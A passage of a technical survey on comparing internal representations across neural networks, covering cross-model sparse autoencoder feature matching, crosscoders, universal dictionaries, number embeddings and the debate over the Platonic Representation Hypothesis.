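Whether a pair passes also depends on which output is measured. Classifiers often use a single vector that summarises the image instead of the vectors for all its patches. When Karl Li measured effects on that vector at DINOv2's eleventh layer, 47 pairs that had passed on the full output failed, and 34 that had failed on the full output passed. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two representations that are exactly similar for one task are also exactly similar for any coarser version of it. For example, two representations that are exactly similar for identifying dog breeds are also exactly similar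 for telling small breeds from large ones, but the reverse need not hold.

Agreement at one layer may also disappear at the next. Karl Li found a pair at DINOv2's eleventh layer with a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, measured on images not used to select the pair. The one remaining block raised the error to 0.408, and the final rescaling step raised it to 0.451. Karl Li found pairs with the opposite pattern at the sixth layer. One had a layer error of 0.267, just above the limit, but an output error of 0.174, so the later layers had made the two features' effects more alike.

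## Finding shared features in different models

Karl Li could compare decoder directions by their cosine because both SAEs described the same layer. This doesn't work for two different models, because their activation spaces have no common axes. A direction has 2,048 coordinates in the language model Gemma-1-2B and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, so their cosine is undefined. Even when the widths agree, the cosine can mislead. Suppose one model has coffee at (1, 0) and tea at (0, 1), and a second model is a copy whose activation space is rotated by 90 degrees, with the later weights rotated to match. The copy's direction for coffee is (0, 1), so the cosine pairs it with the first model's tea. All the methods for finding shared features start instead from the fact that both models can receive the same inputs.

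### Features that respond to the same words

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran pairs of language models on the same text and paired each SAE feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most highly. Li and colleagues used the same best-partner rule for units, and a threshold on these correlations would allow the same chains of near matches. The models must split text into the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues compared closely related models, such as two sizes of Pythia or two generations of Gemma.

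They then filtered the pairs, usually keeping about 20%. They removed features that responded mainly to padding, spaces or punctuation, pairs of features with no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner.

After pairing the features, Lan and colleagues tested whether the two dictionaries arrange them in the same way. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) and a version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) that first drops directions with little variance. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the CCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairings scored 0.0004. CCA ignores uneven stretching and RSA does not, so the paired features seem to have related arrangements, but not nearly the same shape.

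Features for a single topic also often matched. In two Pythia models, 24 pairs of features for emotions had a CCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. But features for countries in the two generations of Gemma did not score significantly higher than shuffled pairs.

These scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, and requiring a common keyword favours pairs that agree. Some pairs may also have matched by chance. The Gemma comparisons used 22,500 tokens, so a feature active on 0.2% of tokens would be active only about 45 times, and its best partner was chosen from 16,384 candidates. Lan and colleagues report that changing the number of tokens made little difference to their results.

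Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) later removed the need for a common tokenizer in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They align the two models' tokens by extending whichever stretch of text is shorter until both cover the same words. If one model splits "coffee" into two tokens and the other keeps it whole, they compare the models only after both have reached the end of the word.

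### One dictionary for two models

Another approach is to train a single dictionary on both models, so that each feature already comes with a direction in each. Lindsey and colleagues introduced such a dictionary, the crosscoder, in 2024. It combines the two models' activation patterns for an input $x$ into one list of feature activations $f_j(x)$, then rebuilds each model's pattern with a separate decoder. For a base model and a chat model made from it,

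$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}.$$

Feature $j$ has one activation but two decoder directions, whose lengths can differ. A feature that helps to rebuild only the chat model should have a base direction of length zero. Researchers therefore use the relative lengths to decide whether a feature is shared:

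$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a feature chat-only if $\Delta_j$ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that the original crosscoder's L1 penalty made many shared features look chat-only. The penalty is proportional to

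$$\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right),$$

and it can mislead in two ways.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's pattern and 0.8 to the base model's whenever it occurs. The feature's activation is 1, and the penalty is 1.6 times the decoder length. The loss for a base direction of length $s$ is then $(0.8-s)^2+1.6s$, which is smallest at $s=0$. The loss for a chat direction of length $s$ is $(1-s)^2+1.6s$, which is smallest at $s=0.2$. The true contributions give $\Delta_j=0.6$, which indicates a shared feature, but the learned lengths give $\Delta_j=1$.

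The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a chat-only feature and one or more base features. If both directions have length 1 and the activation is 1, a single shared feature has a penalty of 2, and two separate features have a penalty of 1 each, which also totals 2. The penalty therefore does not favor the single shared feature.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model. They looked for the multiple $\beta$ of the feature's chat contribution that best fits the base patterns, minimising

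$$\sum_x\lVert\beta f_j(x)d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2,$$

and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 indicates a feature specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 indicates a shared one. They also calculated the ratio separately for the part of the base pattern that the crosscoder rebuilds and the part that it misses. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the missing part, and decoupling puts it in the rebuilt part.

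Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this test. Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of inputs, corrected the problem. BatchTopK puts no direct pressure on decoder lengths, and it discourages splitting a concept in two because both halves count toward the limit on active features. Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK for the same reason.

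Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect the chat model's behaviour. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_j$, added either the top or the bottom half of them to the base model's patterns, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Near the start of a response, adding the top half reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions by 50%, compared with only 6% for the bottom half. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. The chat-only BatchTopK features include one for false statements by the user and several for requests that the model refuses.

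The test for shared features treats the chat model's direction as a direction in the base model's space. That is reasonable for a model and its tuned copy, but not for two unrelated models. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that chat-tuning created from an old one that now activates on different inputs.

### Three vision models with one code

In a universal SAE, each model can produce the shared list of feature activations by itself. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one with 6,144 features on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT image classifier. At each training step, they picked one model at random, encoded its patterns, and rebuilt all three models' patterns from the result.

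More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models. But a feature can be active equally often in two models on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often a feature was active in all three models on the same image patch. Of the patches that activated a feature in DINOv2, 27% activated it in all three models, compared with 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. For roughly the 100 most important features, the proportion was between 50% and 80%. A few features were active almost only in DINOv2, including some for lines that converge towards a vanishing point.

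### Does a joint dictionary discover the match or impose it?

Thasarathan and colleagues say their method imposes alignment during training. They compared each model's decoder directions with those of an SAE trained on that model alone. Only 23% of the directions for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5. Joint training may have created the remaining features or found ones that the separate SAEs missed. The comparison can't show which, because two SAEs trained separately on the same model also learn many different features. Comparing two such SAEs for each model would have shown how much difference to expect without joint training.

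A joint dictionary can also pair directions that represent different things. Suppose one model represents dogs, another represents leashes, and every dog in the training images is on a leash. A single feature with a dog direction in the first model and a leash direction in the second would reconstruct both models' activations perfectly. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that such dictionaries align concepts only by index, while each model keeps its own version of each concept. "Has the same index" is an equivalence relation even if the directions at each index have nothing in common. The common ordering of units that Crisostomi and colleagues used has the same weakness.

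Crosscoders also have a bias towards shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces the training error more. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried to counteract this when they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, two language models from different developers. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model by fixing the other model's decoder directions there at zero. On artificial data with known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually also produced more false positives. In the real models, they found a Qwen-only feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama-only feature for American exceptionalism. But they had reserved 5% of the features for single models before training, so the proportion of exclusive features in the dictionary doesn't show how much Llama and Qwen differ.

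Their best evidence for a real correspondence is a test on directions the crosscoder had not learned. They derived a direction for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, from Llama's activations without using the crosscoder. Its cosine similarity with the crosscoder's 131,072 Llama directions was at most 0.38. They then selected the shared features closest to it and took a weighted average of those features' directions in Qwen. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way as the original direction made Llama. This result would be unlikely if the features were paired arbitrarily.

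In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same features are active in different models when each model's features are selected separately. They trained one dictionary on four language models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). They selected the active features using all four models together for half of the training steps, and using one model alone for the other half. An earlier method, SPARC, had higher correlations between models when features were selected jointly, but joint selection makes the same features active in every model by construction. When features were selected separately for each model, the new dictionary had higher correlations than SPARC, and 1.8 times those of separately trained SAEs with features matched afterwards. On average, 59 of the 128 features selected for each model were the same in all four.

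Training still rewarded this agreement, because each model's feature activations also had to rebuild the other models' patterns. Ognev and colleagues therefore trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and fitted a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. The fourth model's activations correlated with the others' at a median of 0.785, the same as when it took part from the start. The new encoder was still trained to fit the existing features, but those features could not change to suit the fourth model.

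Features were active in similar contexts across the models, but scores for how well each feature affects the output correlated at only 0.48 between models. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models share these features but use them in partly different ways.

A crosscoder may not find the same features when retrained with a different seed, even if the two sets of activations it compares correspond perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when crosscoders were trained on two identical copies of a layer of Pythia-1.4B, only 2% to 3% of the top 50 features reappeared with another seed. About 91% reappeared when the crosscoder handled each copy's largest principal component separately, compared with 3% when it handled a random direction separately. One dominant direction can therefore make the list of shared features depend almost entirely on the seed.

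### Concepts as sets of images

A set of images can serve as a common standard for comparing two models because it doesn't belong to either model's activation space. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) defines a visual concept as "the equivalence class of images that produce similar activation patterns". Its method, RSVC, compares two image classifiers one object class at a time.

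1. For each model, take the images that it assigns to the class, cut them into patches and record the layer's activation matrix $A$.
2. Approximate $A$ by a product $UW$. The ten rows of $W$ are the model's concept directions, and each column of $U$ shows how strongly one concept is present in each patch.
3. Pool the two models' patches and recalculate $U$ for each model on the whole pool.
4. Fit a sparse linear map that predicts the first model's $U$ from the second model's activations, then do the reverse. The correlation between a concept's predicted and actual values is its similarity score.

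Kondapaneni and colleagues first tried RSVC on a difference they had created. They trained one network on bird photographs in which a pink square often marked a single species, the common eider. They trained a second network on photographs in which the square appeared equally often on all species, and it learned to ignore the square. One of the first network's concepts responded to the square, and its similarity score when compared with the second network was about zero. Two of the first network's other concepts still had high scores.

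In ordinary models, most concepts had scores above 0.6, but some important ones scored much lower. A ResNet-50 classifier had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The best prediction of its values from a small vision transformer was too high for pictures of weight plates and gym equipment and too low for pictures with people in them. To see whether such differences matter, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced a concept's values with the predicted ones and ran the classifier's final step. Poorer predictions changed the classifier's answers more often when the concept was important, but had little effect when it was unimportant.

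A high score shows only that a weighted sum of the second model's units can predict the concept, which may not be among that model's own ten.

The definition fails the transitivity requirement, because "produces a similar activation pattern" can hold between A and B and between B and C without holding between A and C. For example, a hand on a barbell may resemble a barbell on a rack, which resembles an empty rack, although the hand on a barbell and the empty rack have little in common. RSVC also doesn't sort patches into classes. It gives every patch a value for each of the ten concepts, so a blue jay's tail against the sky can score highly for both "tail" and "sky".

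We can repair this by treating each concept separately and dividing the patches into those where its strength is above some cut-off and those where it is below. This is better than assigning each patch to its strongest concept, because the patch showing the tail against the sky would then lose one of its two concepts. Being on the same side of the cut-off is an equivalence relation, and different concepts can divide the same patches in different ways. Two models then share a concept exactly if they divide the patches identically.

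Real models will rarely match so precisely, and partial overlap between sets is not transitive. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), which maps several language models into one activation space, compares the inputs that most strongly activate each of 590 candidate features in different models. The median Jaccard index, the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.569. For two sets of equal size, this means about 73% of each set is also in the other.

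### Even numbers and last digits

Arithmetic defines classes of numbers independently of any model. For example, having the same remainder after division by 10 is an equivalence relation that groups whole numbers by their last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such classes to test whether different language models represent numbers in the same way. They examined the token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before its first layer, for the numbers from 0 to 999.

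Their first test looks for repeating patterns. If $e(n)$ is the embedding of $n$ and there are $N$ numbers, the Fourier transform

$$F_\nu=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}e(n)e^{-2\pi i\nu n}$$

is large at $\nu=1/T$ if the embeddings tend to repeat every $T$ numbers. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. These included transformers such as GPT-2, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, models with other architectures such as Mamba and xLSTM, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes.

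The second test is whether a linear classifier can read the remainder from the embedding. Fu and colleagues proved that it can't without some Fourier power at period $T$ or its harmonics, but that with any amount of such power, the classifier may still do little better than guessing. A one-dimensional version of their construction shows why this power isn't enough.

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
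|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First embedding | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Second embedding | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |

In both rows, the odd numbers are on average 1 higher than the even ones, so the Fourier power at period 2 is the same. In the first row, a cut-off at 0.5 separates odd from even. In the second, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, and the best single cut-off classifies only four of the six numbers correctly. With a longer list, its accuracy would approach one half.

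The same thing happened in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several architectures on the same 10 billion tokens and scored the classifier's accuracy on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For remainders after division by 10, a transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network, scored 78. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed at chance even though its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. When they replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the transformer also kept its spikes but fell to chance, so the spikes can come from word frequencies alone.

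Existing models trained on much more text passed the second test for some remainders but not others.

| Model | Division by 2 | By 3 | By 7 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 99.4 | −3.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 100.0 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

Fu and colleagues tested eight models, all of which could distinguish even from odd numbers and identify the last digit almost perfectly. Because the researchers compared each model with the same arithmetical classes rather than with the next model in a chain, small mismatches could not add up. But they fitted a new classifier for each model, so two models with perfect scores may still arrange the ten digits differently.

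Which remainders a model learns also depends on how numbers are written in its training data. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, using numbers that span several tokens. In base 10, the networks learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they learned those for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the classifiers did no better than guessing.

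## Whether separately trained vision and language models converge

Fu and colleagues compared models that had all learned from text. A vision model and a language model may share no training data, yet Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that such networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. Photographs and captions are like shadows of the same events, and Huh and colleagues think large models trained on either will come to represent those events.

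### Why two models might converge

Huh and colleagues argue that models that perform more tasks should have more similar representations, because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. They also argue that if one representation is best for a given training goal, large networks are more likely to get close to it than small ones. They add that deep networks favour simple solutions, and that this preference grows with size.

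They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world, in which each event produces exactly one picture and exactly one text. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, it can reach a best solution in which

$$f(a)^\top f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + c,$$

where $f(a)$ is the activation pattern for observation $a$, $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together, and $c$ is a constant. If dogs and leashes occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the right-hand side is $\log 4 + c$. Pictures and texts correspond one to one, so these probabilities are the same for both. The constant cancels when we compute distances, so a network trained on pictures and a network trained on texts place the events at the same distances from one another.

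The argument fails when one caption fits many pictures or a picture shows something its caption omits. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that words may not convey a total solar eclipse and that a belief in the freedom of speech is hard to photograph.

### Counting shared neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers use pictures with captions. They give the pictures to one model and the captions to the other, and treat each picture and its caption as one item. Huh and colleagues then calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in model $A$, the overlap for $n$ items is

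$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Here is an invented example with five items, two neighbours each, and models that place everything on a line.

| Item | Position in vision model | Nearest two | Position in language model | Nearest two | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | Wolf, cat | 0 | Cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | Dog, cat | 4 | Car, cat | 1 |
| Cat | 3 | Wolf, dog | 1 | Dog, wolf | 2 |
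| Car | 7 | Bus, cat | 6 | Wolf, bus | 1 |
| Bus | 9 | Car, cat | 10 | Car, wolf | 1 |

The models share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.7. Two unrelated models would share $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours on average, which is 0.5 here, so the observed overlap is only 0.2 above chance. The overlap also does not depend on how far away the neighbours are, so squaring every distance in one model would leave it unchanged.

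Huh and colleagues measured the overlap between sets of ten neighbours, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.01. For each pair of models, they reported the highest overlap between any two layers. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models and did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. But the overlap reached only about 0.16, or between one and two of the ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

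### Scores that grow with the model

Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two features of larger models can raise similarity scores even when the models' representations are no more alike.

The first is width. When there are few inputs, even unrelated layers have a centred kernel alignment (CKA) above zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after random shuffling as $\sqrt{D_AD_B}/(n-1)$, where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the layers' effective numbers of dimensions. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.10 for two layers with 100 effective dimensions and 0.39 for two with 400. The chance level of neighbour overlap is 0.01 in both cases. Width can also inflate the estimated CKA of related layers. Gröger and colleagues describe pairs with a true CKA of, for example, 0.25, whose estimated CKA approaches 1 as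 the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed.

The second is depth. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs of layers between them, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 288.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure called null calibration.

1. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
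2. Recalculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that separates the top 5% of the scores, including the original one, from the rest.
4. If the original score $s$ is above $\tau$, report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$. Otherwise report 0.

Calibration can change which pair of models looks most alike. If a pair of small models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, its calibrated score is 0.25. A pair of larger models that scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 has a calibrated score of only 0.17.

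Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration procedure to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, another measure that uses all the distances, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items showed no agreement after calibration, which suggests that the models agree about which items are neighbours but not about how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours.

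Shi and colleagues object that the correction may itself have removed the global trend. The threshold for CKA follows the pair of layers with the highest chance level, and this level can grow faster than the score. In the LLaMA-1 family, the rank correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration, although the family had only three sizes. When they instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its sign in all four model families they tested.

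The trend in neighbour overlap isn't entirely reliable either. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, it was 0.84 with Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, which limits extreme activations, but −0.92 when Shi and colleagues only scaled each pattern to length 1. The evidence that vision and language models share more neighbours than expected by chance is much stronger than the evidence about how this overlap changes with model size.

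### Neighbours or distances?

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure, based on which items are neighbours, with global measures, based on distances. These measures differ both in scale and in whether they depend on distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences.

They needed a global measure that ignores distances, and chose the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the five-item example, each tree links the items in order along the line. The vision model's tree has the links dog–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–car and car–bus, and the language model's has dog–cat, cat–wolf, wolf–car and car–bus. The trees share two of their four links, so the tree overlap is 0.5. For the same 204 pairs of models, calibrated tree overlap was always above chance and generally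 rose with model size. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well the models agree about its length. If the two lengths, after rescaling, are $d$ and $d'$, the weight is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d-\log d'|}{t}\right).$$

A smaller $t$ makes the comparison stricter. For lengths that differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $t=1$, 0.39 at $t=0.1$ and less than 0.0001 at $t=0.01$.

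| Strictness | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $t=1$ | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $t=0.1$ | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $t=0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall because the weights do. More informatively, the trend with model size weakened as the comparison became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, at both local and global scales, but much less on the distances between them. In their view, Gröger and colleagues were right about distances but wrong to limit the agreement to local neighbourhoods.

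The tree is less global than this suggests. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. Nearly all pairs of models also shared more of the other links than expected by chance, so there is some agreement beyond nearest neighbours, but no established trend in the number of these links with model size.

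Shi and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of model order all the distances the same way and differ only in spacing. They fitted one model's squared distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then with any increasing curve. The curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the disagreement than the line did, so the models differ in which items are farther apart.

### The nearest one per cent

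In a collection of only 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbour may have little to do with the picture. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore added more items in *Back into Plato's Cave*. For one vision model and one language model, the ten-neighbour overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. In a large collection, the vision model matches a photograph of a car to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches the photograph's caption to one about the same make of car.

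When the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. But 1% of a collection of 15 million is 150,000 items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also regard the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found as coarse.

Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection. But in their tests, the overlap between language models that differed only in their seed hardly changed as the collection grew. So a larger collection doesn't necessarily lower the overlap, and the fall for vision and language models indicates that they disagree about fine detail.

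The choice of text also matters. Koepke and colleagues found that, among recent language models, neighbour overlap no longer rose with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the upward trend with better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a knowledge test and neighbour overlap was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. The overlap exceeded 0.3 with good captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. They again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so these results don't show agreement on fine detail.

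A model's training text may matter more than its size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model with 33 million parameters, trained on the texts that accompany 50 million web images, reached an overlap of 0.125 on the original Wikipedia test, equal to language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. But in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) find that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations, and they attribute this to the data. If so, larger models will not fix it.

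### Translation without a dictionary

All of these comparisons require knowing which caption belongs to which picture. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the representations of two text embedding models could be matched without paired examples. Their stronger claim, which they called the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that models with the same kind of data and training goal converge so closely that one can learn to translate between their representations from unpaired vectors alone.

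The vec2vec method trains small networks to map each model's vectors into a common space, and from there into the other model's space.

- Another network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail.
- A vector that goes into the common space and back to its own model should return almost unchanged.
- So should a vector that goes to the other model and back.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between vectors.

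No single requirement is enough. A translator that swapped cats and dogs in both directions would still return every vector to its starting point, so it would meet the round-trip requirement despite the mistake. In one test, removing any one of the round-trip requirement, the inner-product requirement or the comparison in the common space reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

For each pair of models, Jha and colleagues trained a translator on two separate sets of a million text passages. They then translated new vectors and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the other model came from the same text. It did in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair. Some of the easiest pairs needed no translation because the two models shared a base model and their vectors already matched. But translation also worked between models with different bases. For Granite and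 GTR, it found the right text 99% of the time, while untranslated vectors almost never did.

Accuracy varied more on medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, ranging from 1% to 100%. Translating into the space of CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, succeeded at most 35% of the time, and this test used only texts. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. When they reduced the number of vectors from one of the models from a million to 10,000, accuracy fell to 1% in the pair they tested, although 50,000 gave 81%.

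*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a later test that used people instead of models, with vectors learned separately from each person's brain scans as they looked at natural images. Rotations found without paired examples could translate one person's vectors into another's. Matching everyone to a common space improved the results, which suggests that the translations between different pairs of people were largely consistent. Both studies used only one kind of input, text in the first and images in the second, so neither shows that a vision model and a language model can be matched this way.

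### Shared neighbours without a shared concept

Two models can give every picture the same nearest neighbours and still differ in their concepts. In the earlier example, two networks had clusters for cats, ships, trucks and dogs, and the second was a copy of the first with the cat and ship clusters exchanged. If each cluster is tight and contains eleven pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of any picture are the other ten in its cluster, in both networks. The neighbour overlap is then exactly 1, but only the first network has a direction that separates animals from vehicles. Comparing the spanning trees would hardly reveal the difference, because 40 of the 43 links in each tree lie inside the clusters.

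A neighbourhood is also not an equivalence class. The relation isn't symmetric, because in the five-item example the cat is one of the car's two nearest neighbours in the vision model, but the car is not one of the cat's. It isn't transitive either, because the wolf is a neighbour of the cat but not of the car. The number of neighbours is also arbitrary, since a picture of a dog gets ten neighbours whether the collection contains three dogs or three hundred.

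Translation and rotation come closer to matching single concepts, but because they match whole layers, they pair meaningless directions as well as meaningful ones. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) accordingly separates the Platonic hypothesis, that models share a space up to some transformation, from the further assumption of sparsity that concept dictionaries rely on.

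In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) start from words, so they don't have to search for the directions. For each word, they calculate the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then fit a rotation between two models on some of the words and test it on others. They fitted one such rotation on 1,446 words between Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned only from text, and Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. They took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it, and added it to Qwen3-VL's internal states. Qwen3-VL then described a photograph of a dog as an elephant.

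Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, which could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. They fitted a rotation on almost 600 class names and tested it on 120 others. The rotated direction for a word raised the score of the corresponding class above the scores of almost all other classes. Directions from the classifiers could also steer language models.

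This is the best evidence in the debate for shared directions and is hard to reconcile with a complete failure of alignment. It is still compatible with Gideoni and colleagues' result, since an approximate match between the directions for nouns is a much weaker claim than a match between whole representations. Murphy and Brostow also supplied the correspondence between words and classes when they fitted the rotation.

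### Does a place among others fix a meaning?

Defenders of convergence can reply to these objections by locating concepts in the relations between a model's internal states. Huh and colleagues characterise a representation by how similar it makes different inputs to one another. If a concept is its position among other concepts, as in Churchland's state-space semantics, then two models with the same arrangement share their concepts, even if the individual directions differ. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends a common semantic structure across different kinds of data and relates it to the question of how symbols get their meaning. But it rejects the Platonic version because a probability distribution over events is not a representation and so can't be what representations converge to.

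The relations among a model's internal states may fit more than one assignment of meanings. If two models each place north, east, south and west at the corners of a square, the corners can be matched in eight ways that preserve every distance, but only one matches all four directions correctly. A less regular arrangement has fewer such matches, and the success of vec2vec suggests that text embeddings are irregular enough for one match to stand out.

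Even a unique match doesn't settle what the matched states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, which philosophers have long discussed for mental states. If a state occurs in response to dogs and also to foxes at dusk, it might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. Its similarities to other states are the same on either interpretation, so even a perfect match between two models that both confuse foxes with dogs wouldn't show which interpretation is correct.

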